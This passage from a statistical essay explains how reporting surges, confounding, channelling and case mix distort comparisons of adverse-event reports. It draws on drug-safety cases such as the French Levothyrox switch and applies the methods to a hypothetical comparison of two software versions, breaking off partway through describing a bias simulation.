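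Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, reject the description of the episode as a health scare. They argue that people report only a small part of the harm that drugs do, and that the media coverage led patients to report harm they would otherwise not have reported. In terms of the reporting identity, they attribute the surge to a higher reporting probability, while the "scare" account attributes much of it to mistaken reports. The ratio of 462 reports to 14 does not measure how much more harmful the new tablets were on either account.

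In Israel, the composition of Eltroxin changed in 2011 without clinicians knowing. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that clinicians saw patients with symptoms of an underactive or overactive thyroid but did not connect the symptoms with the tablets. Only some of the cases reached the health ministry, which did not require clinicians to report them, so the low count was not evidence that the new formulation was safe. The cases also suggest that publicity alone did not cause the complaints elsewhere, because these clinicians noticed hormonal problems before anyone told them about the change.

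### What French health records added

In France the dispute was much larger, and researchers could check the reports against health records. In 2017 Merck replaced the lactose in its thyroxine tablets, Levothyrox, with mannitol and citric acid. *Comparison of Safety Profiles of the New and Old Formulations of Levothyroxine* counted reports over two periods of about 15 months, including some that the company or others had asked for:

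| | Old formula, 2015–2016 | New formula, 2017–2018 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 295 | 42,775 | 145 |
| Medically confirmed reports | 149 | 5,503 | 37 |

Counting only medically confirmed reports lowers the ratio from 145 to 37, so most of the surge came from patients. They reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, or 42% of all those collected in France that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. In mid-September the government announced that the old formula would return. According to AFP's *France restores old thyroid drug after complaints over new one* (2017), France had been through a scandal seven years earlier over Mediator, a diabetes drug that caused fatal heart problems. Patients therefore had some reason to doubt assurances about a drug.

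EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019) used national insurance data, which do not depend on anyone deciding to report. The study covered more than 2 million patients and found no increase in deaths, hospital stays or sick leave of at least a week. It also found no increase in the use of painkillers, migraine drugs or other treatments for the kinds of symptoms reported. The risk of taking any sick leave rose by 2%, but it rose by a similar amount among people on diabetes tablets.

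Visits to doctors did increase, and EPI-PHARE found that the average rose from 6.08 per patient in 2016 to 6.20 in 2017, or about one extra visit for every eight patients. The extra visits were to general practitioners and hormone specialists and took place between August and October, when the controversy was at its height. They could reflect illness, worry or a doctor's wish to check the dose. The French medicines agency, ANSM, concluded that the data did not support the idea that the new formula was itself toxic, and that they reflected the difficulties some patients had with the change. Of the patients who started the new formula between April and June 2017, 18% had moved to another product by the end of the year.

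According to ANSM, reports of serious cases later fell by 90% for Levothyrox and by 67% for other thyroxine products. The fall for the other products suggests that waning attention explains part of the fall for Levothyrox. Some of the rest may be because patients who had done badly on the new formula stopped taking it.

The cohort makes a large increase in serious harm very unlikely. It provides weaker evidence about tiredness or hair loss that never led to a prescription, and the average could stay unchanged even if the absorbed dose rose in some patients and fell in others. The patients' association AFMT has published a laboratory analysis that it calls "significant proof" of a problem, though not indisputable proof. In a response quoted by The Connexion, officials rejected the analysis because it lacked reference samples and did not name the laboratory.

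### The same product under another label

An authorised generic is the brand-name tablet sold under a different label, so any difference between its reporting rate and the brand's must come from the label, the patients or the way people report. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of a new name from the effect of a new tablet.

Suppose people send 10 reports per 100,000 prescriptions of a brand, 18 for its authorised generic and 20 for an ordinary generic from another company. The ordinary generic has twice the brand's reporting rate, but that ratio has two parts:

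**20 ÷ 10 = (18 ÷ 10) × (20 ÷ 18) = 1.8 (label) × 1.11 (tablet)**

Most of the apparent difference arises even when patients take the brand's own tablets under a generic label. The factor of 1.8 may include real symptoms, because people who expect a drug to harm them can develop headaches or nausea as a result (the nocebo effect). Comparing the brand with an authorised generic can distinguish these symptoms from the tablet's pharmacological effects, but not from a greater readiness to report.

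The calculation assumes that similar patients take the two generics and view them the same way. If the authorised generic keeps the brand's familiar shape and colour, patients may trust it more, which would make the 1.8 too low. Reports must also identify which of the three products the patient took, but most of the epilepsy drug reports that Bohn and colleagues read did not.

In 2017 the New Zealand government switched 45,000 patients from either the branded version of the antidepressant venlafaxine or an earlier generic to another generic, Enlafax. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* lists press articles from the following year in which patients said that Enlafax worked less well and caused nausea, headaches and suicidal thoughts. Because everyone had moved to Enlafax, nobody could compare these complaints with those of patients who had received their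 old tablet under a new label. A software company can create that comparison by giving some users a new version number and icon without changing the code.

### Publicity about a single harm

So far B's users have reported both harm and frozen screens twice as readily as A's. Now suppose that they report freezes no more readily than A's users, at 10%, and that only a television programme about B's harm has brought the reporting of that harm to 20%. B still has 276 harm reports, but 150 freeze reports instead of 300. The ROR is then 4.84 instead of 2.42, the same as when better sign-in software halved the freezes. At least three situations produce exactly these counts:

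| What is different about B | B's harms per 100,000 sessions | Harm reported | B's freezes per 100,000 sessions | Freezes reported | True rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity about the harm | 46 | 20% | 50 | 10% | 2.42 |
| Better sign-in software | 46 | 20% | 25 | 20% | 2.42 |
| More harm | 92 | 10% | 50 | 10% | 4.84 |

The company could identify the second row from its logs of frozen screens. To tell the first row from the third, it would need a count of harms that does not depend on reporting, as in the French cohort.

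Dates sometimes help. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest following disproportionality over time if an analyst suspects stimulated reporting. Suppose that the programme went out halfway through B's period of use and raised the reporting of harm from 10% to 30%, which gives the same average of 20%:

| | B's harm reports | B's freeze reports | ROR against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 69 | 75 | 2.42 |
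| After the programme | 207 | 75 | 7.26 |
| Whole period | 276 | 150 | 4.84 |

If B had fewer freezes or more harm from the start, the ROR would be 4.84 in both halves. Here the jump coincides with the programme, which suggests that publicity caused it, although a faulty update in the same week would produce the same pattern. The date of receipt is more useful for this check than the date of harm, because people who report after a broadcast often describe harm that happened before it. If the coverage began on launch day, there is no earlier period to compare.

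### How much can reporting explain?

An analyst who can't measure the difference in reporting can still ask how large it would have to be. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, derive a bound for groups of people who use the same system, such as men and women who received the same vaccine. Three ratios enter into it:

- A group's over-representation is its share of reports divided by its share of users.
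- Its relative risk is its harm rate divided by the average for all users.
- Its relative reporting ratio is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number for all users.

Over-representation is the same as the group's reports per user divided by the average reports per user. Since reports per user equal harms per user times reports per harm,

**over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting ratio**

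If the over-representation is at least β and the relative reporting ratio is at most b, it follows that

**relative risk ≥ β ÷ b**

In the paper's example, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and no group has more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. The limit b, which is 1.25 here, has to allow for mistaken reports as well as readiness to report, because both affect the number of reports per harm.

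For product versions, the analyst treats each version's users as a group and needs each version's share of use, counted or estimated as described above. Version B has 93.6% of the reports and 75% of the sessions, an over-representation of 1.25. That looks small because the formula compares B with an average that consists mostly of B. Even if B had every report, the figure would be only 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33.

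Comparing B directly with A avoids this. By the same algebra, if B has at most k times as many reports per harm as A,

**rate ratio ≥ reporting rate ratio ÷ k**

With a reporting rate ratio of 4.84, the harm rate ratio is at least 2.42 if k is 2 and at least 1.61 if k is 3. Reporting could account for the whole gap only if B had 4.84 times as many reports per harm as A. Whether that is plausible depends on the product's history. Weekly reports on the New Zealand tablets rose about fiftyfold, so an analyst who sets k at 2 for a version that has been in the news needs evidence for that choice.

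### Two tests on real data

Dai and colleagues turned the idea into a test that checks, after each report, whether any group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users by more than chance would explain. The version they recommend works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the group's share of reports is above that level. With 29 groups, the test raises an alarm once the winnings on a group reach 290 units. This keeps the chance of ever wrongly declaring any group over-represented to at most 10%, however often anyone checks the results.

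They first applied it to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, with groups defined by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group sent mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of reporting. If that assumption holds, the reports from any group above that rate must include some true cases. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β at 3, it flagged the men on 5 April, after 80 reports.

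Later research confirmed that young men were most at risk, so the test gave the right answer with little data. But Dai and colleagues knew in advance to look at myocarditis. They also had to estimate each group's share of the vaccinated population by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. The test holds these shares fixed, although vaccination of 12- to 15-year-olds began only in May. A new version's share of use changes similarly while people are switching to it, so comparing versions would require updating the shares as reports arrive.

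The second test used 2019 records of US mortgage applications to three large lenders. The harm was the refusal of a loan to somebody whose debts were modest for their income. Nobody had reported these refusals, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports under three assumptions about who would complain. Because the records showed every refusal, they could also calculate the true relative risk of each group that the test flagged. With β at 1.8 and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, the averages over repeated runs were:

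| Who reports | Highest relative reporting ratio of any group (b) | Guaranteed relative risk (1.8 ÷ b) | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1.29 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 2.3 | 0.78 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 0.67 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

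Although the bound in the last two rows is below 1 and guarantees nothing, the test still flagged groups with a much higher risk than average. But when β was 1.6 and most reports came from applicants with poor finances, a faster, approximate form of the test raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

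## Differences in who used each version and for what

With frozen screens as the reference event, the ROR of 2.42 between versions B and A comes entirely from B's larger share of high-risk sessions. An analyst can discover this only by learning something about who used each version and for what.

### Confounding by indication and channelling

People take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke, so raw report counts can make insulin seem to cause strokes. In the World Health Organization's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke (the kind caused by a blocked artery) in people taking insulin, against 114 expected from the reports on other drugs, a ratio of 1.46. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 strokes with insulin against 166 expected, a ratio of 0.49.

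Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for choosing a product also affects the risk of harm. The reversed ratio is not evidence that insulin prevents strokes, because people on other diabetes drugs may differ from insulin users in other ways, such as age.

Products with the same purpose can still have different users. Channelling means steering higher-risk or lower-risk users towards a particular product or version. Rubino and Roskell, in *Risk of Suicide During Treatment With Venlafaxine, Citalopram, Fluoxetine, and Dothiepin*, compared 219,088 adults given one of these four antidepressants between 1995 and 2005. The venlafaxine group included more people who had attempted suicide before or whose depression was severe or hard to treat. Before adjustment, the suicide rate with venlafaxine was 2.44 times that with citalopram. After adjustment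 for the recorded risk factors, it was 1.70 times that with citalopram, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 3.80. The researchers thought unrecorded differences between the patients might explain much or all of the remaining excess.

Case mix can also hide a difference. Fusaroli and colleagues found 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride, a drug that mostly men take, against 47 expected, a gap that chance could explain. Men rarely get breast cancer, so a comparison with reports from both sexes set the expected number far too high. Among men alone there were 47 reports against 1 expected. (Studies based on patient registries disagree about whether the drug is the cause.)

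### How versions end up with different users

The first people to install a new version have usually chosen to do so. They may be enthusiasts who try every feature, which exposes them to more danger, or experts who avoid mistakes others make. Doctors may first try a new drug on patients for whom the old one has failed. For instance, they gave newer anti-inflammatory painkillers disproportionately to people already prone to stomach bleeding. A ratio comparing versions in the first months after a release can therefore be too high or too low.

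People who stay on an old version also differ from those who switch. Some have old hardware, and some hospitals must test new software before they use it on patients. Suppose that 80% of version A's low-risk sessions and none of its high-risk ones move to a new version that is exactly as dangerous. Version A is left with 180,000 low-risk and 100,000 high-risk sessions, which cause 18 and 100 harms. A's harm rate rises from 19 to 42 per 100,000 sessions, although nothing about it has changed. The new version has only low-risk sessions and a rate of 10, so it appears four times as safe.

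People tend to give a more capable version harder tasks. Someone who trusted A to tidy up a letter may ask B to draft a contract, where a mistake does more harm. This may be why B has a larger share of high-risk use in the running example. Whether the comparison should include the effect of that riskier use depends on the question the analyst chose at the start. The methods below are for comparing the versions in the same kind of use.

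### Stratification

Suppose each report in the running example records whether the use was low-risk or high-risk. The analyst can then divide the reports into two groups, or strata, and calculate a separate ROR for each.

| Kind of use | A: harm | A: reference | B: harm | B: reference | ROR, B to A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9 | 45 | 36 | 180 | 1.0 (0.45 to 2.23) |
| High-risk | 10 | 5 | 240 | 120 | 1.0 (0.33 to 2.99) |
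| All | 19 | 50 | 276 | 300 | 2.42 (1.39 to 4.21) |

Both versions have one harm report for every five reference reports in low-risk use, and two harm reports for every reference report in high-risk use. The crude ROR of 2.42 arose only because most of B's harm reports come from high-risk use and fewer of A's do.

Mantel-Haenszel pooling combines the strata into one ratio. With a and b for B's harm and reference reports, c and d for A's, and n for all reports in the stratum:

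**pooled ROR = sum of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ n) = (6 + 3.2) ÷ (6 + 3.2) = 1.0**

The pooled 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 1.91. It contains the correct answer, which the crude interval excluded, but it is too wide to show that the versions are equally dangerous.

Case mix can even make a safer version look more dangerous. If B were 20% safer in each kind of use, it would have about 29 harm reports in low-risk use and 192 in high-risk use. The pooled ROR would be 0.8, but the crude ROR would still be 1.94. Someone who relied on the crude ROR would choose A, the less safe version.

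Pooling assumes that the difference between the versions is about the same in every stratum. If B instead caused half as much harm as A in low-risk use and 1.5 times as much in high-risk use, it would have 18 and 360 harm reports, and the pooled ROR would be 0.77 even though B is more dangerous in high-risk use. Fusaroli and colleagues found a similar pattern in reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone. There were fewer reports than expected for all ages together (297 against 350), but more than expected among patients aged 75 to 86 (58 against 34) and among older patients (31 against 13). Analysts should therefore publish the ratio for each stratum alongside the pooled one.

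Each added characteristic multiplies the number of strata. Two sexes, five age groups and three kinds of task make 30 strata, and version A has only 19 harm reports to divide among them.

### Standardisation

An analyst who knows how many sessions of each kind the versions had can calculate rates instead of odds. Standardisation recomputes each version's rate as if all versions had the same case mix. In low-risk use, A has 10 harm reports per million sessions and B has 20. In high-risk use, the figures are 100 and 200. With B's mix of 60% low-risk and 40% high-risk use, the rates are:

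**A: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 100) = 46 reports per million sessions**

**B: (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 200) = 92 reports per million sessions**

Standardisation lowers the reporting rate ratio from 4.84 to 2 by removing the factor of 2.42 that came from case mix. The remaining factor of 2 came from reporting.

Any other mix would give the same ratio here, because B's reported rate is twice A's in both kinds of use. The choice of mix matters when the ratio differs between kinds of use. If B's true harm rate is half of A's in low-risk use and 1.5 times A's in high-risk use, its overall true rate is 1.03 times A's with A's mix and 1.37 times A's with B's mix. Neither matches the pooled ROR of 0.77, because Mantel-Haenszel pooling weights each stratum according to its report counts, not how common that kind of use is. An organisation deciding whether to switch should use its own mix of tasks.

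Standardisation can also put great weight on a few reports. In the calculation above, 40 of A's 46 reports per million come from its rate in high-risk use, which is based on 10 reports. If nobody had used A for high-risk tasks, there would be no rate to reweight, and the reports could not show how A would have performed on those tasks.

### Restriction to one purpose

A simpler remedy is to keep only the reports that concern one purpose. *Pharmacovigilance of Androgen Receptor Pathway Inhibitors in Prostate Cancer* compared reports on each drug only with other reports on patients of the same disease, age range and sex. Analysts can also leave out reports that mention another likely cause. Fusaroli and colleagues found 512 reports of cough with hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, against 455 expected. Many patients take it with ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause coughs. Without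 the reports that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, there were 322 reports of cough, against 331 expected.

Restricting the analysis to one use leaves fewer reports, and the result applies only to that use. It also changes the comparison group, which can create a new distortion, as Fusaroli and colleagues show with the leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel. They found 70 reports of anaemia against 23 expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, so they kept only the reports that gave leukaemia as the reason for treatment, and the excess disappeared (33 reports against 36 expected). However, a third of the remaining comparison reports concerned three drugs associated with anaemia. The original excess may have come from the illness, or the reports on those three drugs may have masked a real effect.

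### Active comparators

An active comparator is another product that people use for the same purpose. In a direct comparison of A and B, A is the active comparator, as long as people use both versions for the same things. If people can use B for things that A could not do, A is not a suitable comparator for those uses.

Alkabbani and Gamble (2023), in *Active‐comparator restricted disproportionality analysis for pharmacovigilance signal detection studies*, applied the idea to SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. They compared these drugs' reports with all others in the FDA's database, with those on other diabetes drugs, and with those on DPP-4 inhibitors alone, another type of diabetes drug. The last comparison gave these adjusted RORs:

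| Event | Adjusted ROR, SGLT2 to DPP-4 inhibitors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Fractures | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Genital and urinary infections | 2.54 | 2.26 to 2.86 |
| Amputations | 22.64 | 15.32 to 33.42 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 91.49 | 70.66 to 118.48 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is a known effect of these drugs, so the method detected a real harm. Alkabbani and Gamble expect the method to reduce false signals because it reduces channelling. But a reporting odds ratio of 91 does not mean that the drugs multiply the risk by 91. Publicity about a particular harm can still affect the ratio, even when the comparator has the same purpose.

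*Disproportionate reporting of euglycaemic and diabetic ketoacidosis with SGLT-2 inhibitors* adds a useful check by including negative controls, which are events that the drugs should not affect. Compared with all other reports in the FDA's database, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 67.4 for ketoacidosis, 0.66 for fractures and 0.75 for road accidents. The paper counts both controls as passed because neither produced a signal. That standard is enough for screening, but in a comparison of versions an unaffected event should have an ROR of 1, and both controls had confidence intervals entirely below 1. Part of the shortfall may come from the many ketoacidosis reports, which increase the drugs' total reports and so reduce the share of every other event. In the Japanese database, the two controls had RORs of 1.13 and 1.00, much closer to 1.

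A more direct test of comparators gave mixed results. *Comparators in Pharmacovigilance* (2024) took two well-studied pairs of drug and event that were prone to stimulated reporting, and treated any signal for them as false. One pair was the blood thinner rivaroxaban and liver damage. The other was the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin and acute kidney injury. For each pair, the study tried the full database and two kinds of active comparator as the reference:

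| Drug and event | Reports included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban, liver damage | Whole period | No false signal with any comparator |
| Rivaroxaban, liver damage | First period after approval only | False signals, worse with active comparators |
| Canagliflozin, kidney injury | Whole period | False signals, weaker with active comparators |
| Canagliflozin, kidney injury | Before the FDA's warning only | False signals weaker with every comparator |

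In the study, the choice of comparator had no consistent effect on the estimates, while the choice of period changed them considerably. The two pairs show that an active comparator can make a bias worse, but they are too few to rank the methods. The failure with rivaroxaban came just after approval, the period that matters most for a new version. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to state the reference group in a study's objectives, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one afterwards.

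Reports about an active comparator can also mask a harm. Bai, Douros and Gravel investigate this in *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance*, using cardiovascular reports on thiazolidinediones, another group of diabetes drugs. In the running example, if a lawsuit over version A raised its harm reports from 19 to 57, the crude ROR would fall from 2.42 to 0.81, and B would seem safer than A.

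### Regression and propensity scores

Regression can adjust for many characteristics without splitting the reports into small tables. A logistic regression for the running example would be:

**ln(odds that a report concerns harm) = α + β × (1 for version B, 0 for A) + γ × (1 for high-risk use, 0 for low-risk)**

The ROR for reports with the same kind of use is e^β. With either version, the odds are 0.2 in low-risk use and 2 in high-risk use, so e^γ is 10 and e^β is 1. The model can also include terms for age, country and type of reporter. Like pooling, it assumes that the ROR is the same in every group, unless the analyst adds terms that let the ROR vary.

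A propensity score reduces the characteristics to one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics uses B. The analyst then compares people with similar scores. In the running example, 92% of high-risk sessions and 67% of low-risk sessions run on B. Scores estimated from the reports would be higher, at 96% and 80%, because B's users also report more readily. With only one characteristic, comparing reports with the same score is identical to stratification, but the score becomes useful when there are many characteristics, such as 20.

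Both methods need complete information on each person. *Application of a propensity score to adjust for channelling bias with NSAIDs* could compare the two methods, and a combination of them, for newer and older anti-inflammatory painkillers because it had data on the risk factors of every patient who received them. Voluntary reports often lack even basic facts. Gandhi and colleagues excluded 23.3% of the ondansetron reports and 27.7% of the olanzapine reports because they gave no age. Such exclusions can change the comparison if age is missing more often for one product or one kind of event.

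Adjustment can fail even with better records. *Antidepressants and the risk of death in older patients with depression* compared death rates on various antidepressants with the rate on citalopram. For fluoxetine, the ratio was 0.46 before adjustment and 0.86 after, so most of its apparent advantage came from differences between the patients. But St John's wort, a herbal remedy, had a ratio of 0.42 even after adjustment. Switching from citalopram to a herbal remedy is unlikely to prevent more than half of deaths, so the people who took St John's wort were probably healthier in ways that the adjustment did not capture.

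### When reports leave out the kind of use

Suppose that two in five reports on high-risk use don't mention the risk, and that the analyst treats every report without a mention as low-risk:

| What the report says | A: harm | A: reference | B: harm | B: reference | ROR, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use | 6 | 3 | 144 | 72 | 1.0 |
| Low-risk use or nothing | 13 | 47 | 132 | 228 | 2.09 |

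The pooled ROR is 1.86. Most high-risk reports are in the correct group, but adjustment has removed only part of the distortion because the second group still mixes two kinds of use, and version B has more of the dangerous kind.

The same thing happened with insulin. In reports that didn't give diabetes as the reason for treatment, Fusaroli and colleagues still found somewhat more strokes than expected, although the interval just included no difference. Since people take insulin only for diabetes, these reports must have left out the patients' diabetes. The researchers therefore trust a stated reason for treatment more than the absence of one. In databases with so many gaps, they often prefer analyzing subgroups separately to running a regression, whose single result would include the error from the incomplete group.

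In the table above, an analyst who used only the reports that mention high-risk use would get the correct ratio of 1. But that depends on people omitting this information equally often in all four kinds of report. If B's reporting form asked about the task only after an injury, 90% of B's harm reports on high-risk use might mention the risk, compared with 60% of the other high-risk reports. B would then have 216 harm reports in the first row instead of 144, and the ROR would be 1.5.

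If no report records the kind of use, none of these methods can adjust for it, and the analyst has only the crude 2.42. Hammad and colleagues say that researchers often fail to account for confounders because the data source doesn't contain them. They also describe a false signal linking statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of the disease among people taking statins, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk.

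### Adjusting for something the version changed

More adjustment is not always better. Take a different product whose new version keeps people using it for longer at a time. With either version, short sessions cause 10 harms per 100,000 and long sessions cause 40. The company assigns the versions at random, so the users are alike. With the old version 20% of sessions are long, and with the new one 60% are:

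**old version: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) = 16 harms per 100,000 sessions**

**new version: (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 40) = 28 harms per 100,000 sessions**

The new version causes 1.75 times as much harm per session because it makes sessions longer. An analyst who adjusted for session length would remove the effect they wanted to measure, get a ratio of 1, and wrongly conclude that the new version made no difference.

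Selecting reports by something that both the product and the harm affect causes a different problem, called collider bias. Fusaroli and colleagues found 359 reports of heart failure with pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to damage the heart, against 152 expected. When they kept only reports classed as serious, they found 261 against 291 expected, and the known effect no longer appeared. Patients on pembrolizumab are frail, so even their reports of minor events often count as serious and stay in the data. For other drugs, the restriction discards more of the minor events, which raises heart failure's share of the remaining reports. Restricting the whole table to serious reports can cause this bias, but counting only serious harms while keeping all the reference events does not.

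*Causal Inference Tools for Pharmacovigilance* (2025) recommends drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, before choosing what to restrict or adjust for. The analyst should adjust for confounders, which have arrows leading to both the choice of version and the harm, but should not restrict or adjust for colliders, which receive arrows from both. Critics can then see which arrow they dispute, though the graph doesn't prove that its arrows are right.

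The safest characteristics to adjust for are those fixed before anyone received the new version. If a company has usage logs, it can classify people by the tasks they gave version A in the month before B's release. B cannot have changed that classification unless people were already holding back tasks until its release.

### Comparing the same user on both versions

People who have used both versions can serve as their own comparison. One such method, the self-controlled case series, includes only people who suffered the harm and looks at when it happened. Suppose there are 90 of them, each of whom spent 90 days on version A and 30 days on version B. If the versions were equally dangerous, a quarter of the harms, about 22 or 23, should have happened on B. If 30 did, then:

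**rate ratio = (30 harms ÷ 30 days) ÷ (60 harms ÷ 90 days) = 1.5**

Researchers can compare each person's harms on one version with the same person's harms on the other. The person's sex, medical history and habits are the same on both versions, so they don't distort the comparison even if nobody recorded them. The analyst needs the dates on which each person used each version and suffered each harm. Voluntary reports rarely contain these dates, so researchers usually apply the method to insurance or health records.

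Comparing people with themselves at other times does not adjust for circumstances that change from week to week. For example, people start an antibiotic when they have an infection, so pneumonia may be unusually common just after they start, even if the drug does not cause it. One solution is to add an active comparator, a second drug used for the same condition, as *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* did with French health records. It estimated a rate ratio for each drug from that drug's own case series and divided one ratio by the other. If pneumonia is four times as common as usual after both antibiotics, the result is 1, which indicates no difference between them. The study tested the method on 104 drug-outcome pairs that should show an effect and 58 that should not.

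A companion paper with the same main title used US insurance records. It found that active comparators made the method better at ruling out effects that drugs don't have, especially for infections such as pneumonia, but much worse at detecting real effects. In one of the databases, the common antibiotics amoxicillin and cefalexin each showed strong evidence of a raised risk for 73% of the outcomes, and dividing by a raised ratio can cancel a real effect. When the comparator had no association with the outcome and there were enough data, the method detected real effects as well as it did without one.

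The main weakness for product versions is that the same person may use them for different tasks. If everyone in the running example had used both versions and sent the riskier work to B, each person's harm rate would still be 19 per 100,000 sessions on A and 46 on B. A developer of AI models can also hold the task fixed by running the same prompts through both versions.

The order in which people use the versions also biases the comparison. Most people move from A to B and never go back, so they make their beginner's mistakes on A, which makes B look safer than it is. But people who quit the product after an injury on A never use B, so the comparison excludes them. This leaves out some of A's harms and makes B look worse.

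### Forced switches

Sometimes a company or government moves everyone to a new version at once, as happened with thyroxine tablets in New Zealand and France. Users and doctors don't choose the version, so early adoption, loyalty to the old version and doctors' preferences can't distort the comparison at the time of the switch. The date of the harm also identifies the version, even in reports that don't name it.

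The comparison is now between two periods, so anything else that changed between them can be mistaken for an effect of the version. A change in reporting is the most obvious danger, as the surge in New Zealand showed. The two groups also become less alike as time passes. Many French patients soon stopped taking the new formula, and those who had felt worst were probably the most likely to stop. A count from the following year would therefore have made the formula look better than it was for everyone who had to start it. Even after a forced switch, people may also begin to give a more capable version harder tasks within days.

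A group that did not switch helps to separate the version from the period. Suppose a company moves all its users in one region to B and leaves another region on A:

| | Harm ÷ reference reports, before | Harm ÷ reference reports, after | Ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region that switched | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20 | 72 ÷ 240 = 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Region that stayed on A | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 | 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25 | 1.25 |

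The odds also rose by a quarter in the region that did not switch, so the estimate for the switch is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2. Its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 2.56, reflecting chance in all eight counts. The estimate also assumes that the two regions would have followed the same trend without the switch, and news about B that reached only the region using it would violate that assumption. If the company instead moves users to B in randomly chosen batches, those still waiting should resemble those who already have it, and both groups are likely to see the same news.

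## Deciding whether a difference stands

Most of the corrections so far deal with one error at a time. In practice, version B may have riskier users, more publicity and an uncertain number of sessions, and the analyst has to decide whether any difference remains after allowing for all three together.

### Chance and bias

Random variation in the counts shrinks as reports accumulate. Bias is a systematic error, and it stays the same size however many reports arrive.

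The ROR of 2.42 in the running example has a 95% interval of 1.39 to 4.21. More reports on B would hardly narrow it because A has so few. Four times as many reports on A would narrow it to 1.77 to 3.30. But the versions are equally dangerous within each kind of use, so for someone comparing them within one kind of use, the correct ratio is 1, and the narrower interval would exclude it by a wider margin.

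Fusaroli and colleagues give an example of a bias that no test for chance would catch. Up to 1998, the World Health Organization's database had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.03 expected. In 1999 there were 42, against 0.4 expected. Chance could not plausibly explain that many reports, but the vaccine does not cause autism. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link, and the publicity led people to report cases.

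### How much bias would overturn the result?

A tipping-point analysis works backwards from the result and asks how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. The bias factor is the number by which all the errors together have multiplied the true ratio:

**corrected ratio = observed ratio ÷ bias factor**

A bias factor of 1.39 brings the lower limit of the interval to 1, so the data no longer exclude equal harm. A factor of 2.42 brings the estimate to 1. The calculation uses the same division as the bound from Dai and colleagues, but it covers every kind of error, not only differences in reporting.

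Separate errors multiply, so modest ones can together pass a tipping point. Two errors of a factor of 1.2 each combine to 1.44, which is past the first tipping point, and two of 1.56 combine to 2.43, which is just past the second.

It is hard to say whether a bias factor of 2.42 is plausible in the abstract. It becomes easier if the analyst converts it into a fact about users. Suppose that 10% of A's sessions are high-risk and that case mix is the only error:

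| Danger of high-risk use compared with low-risk use | B's high-risk share that brings the lower limit to 1 | B's high-risk share that explains the whole 2.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18% | 40% |
| 3 times | 34% | 95% |
| 2 times | 53% | Impossible |

Someone who knows the product may find it believable that 40% of version B's sessions are high-risk, but absurd that 95% are. If high-risk use is only twice as dangerous as other use, the ratio would reach only 1.82 even if every version B session were high-risk, and something else would have to account for the rest of the difference.

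An apparent lack of difference also has a tipping point. If the ROR were 1 and the bias factor were 0.5, the true harm rate would have doubled. Wrong version labels, for instance, can mask a difference because they usually pull the ratio towards 1.

### Simulating several errors together

Tipping points show how much bias would change the conclusion, but not how likely that much bias is. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to quantify the errors. The analyst can give each error a single value, try a grid of values, or assign each a probability distribution and repeatedly draw random values from it. With several errors, a grid soon has too many combinations to report clearly, which favours random draws.

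They also suggest finding the errors by describing an ideal trial that would answer the question and listing where the actual data depart from it. For versions A and B, the ideal trial would assign people to a version at random, give both groups the same tasks and record every injury. With voluntary reports, users chose their version and their tasks, and an injury was recorded only if somebody decided to report it.

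For the running example, each draw gives one possible rate ratio for the same kind of use:

**rate ratio = (B's reports ÷ A's reports) ÷ (use ratio × reporting ratio × case-mix factor)**

The simulation has five steps:

1. Draw the ratio of B's sessions to A's, with a median of 3 and a 95% range of 2 to 4.5.
2. Draw the ratio of B's reporting probability to A's, with a median of 2 and a range of 1 to 4.
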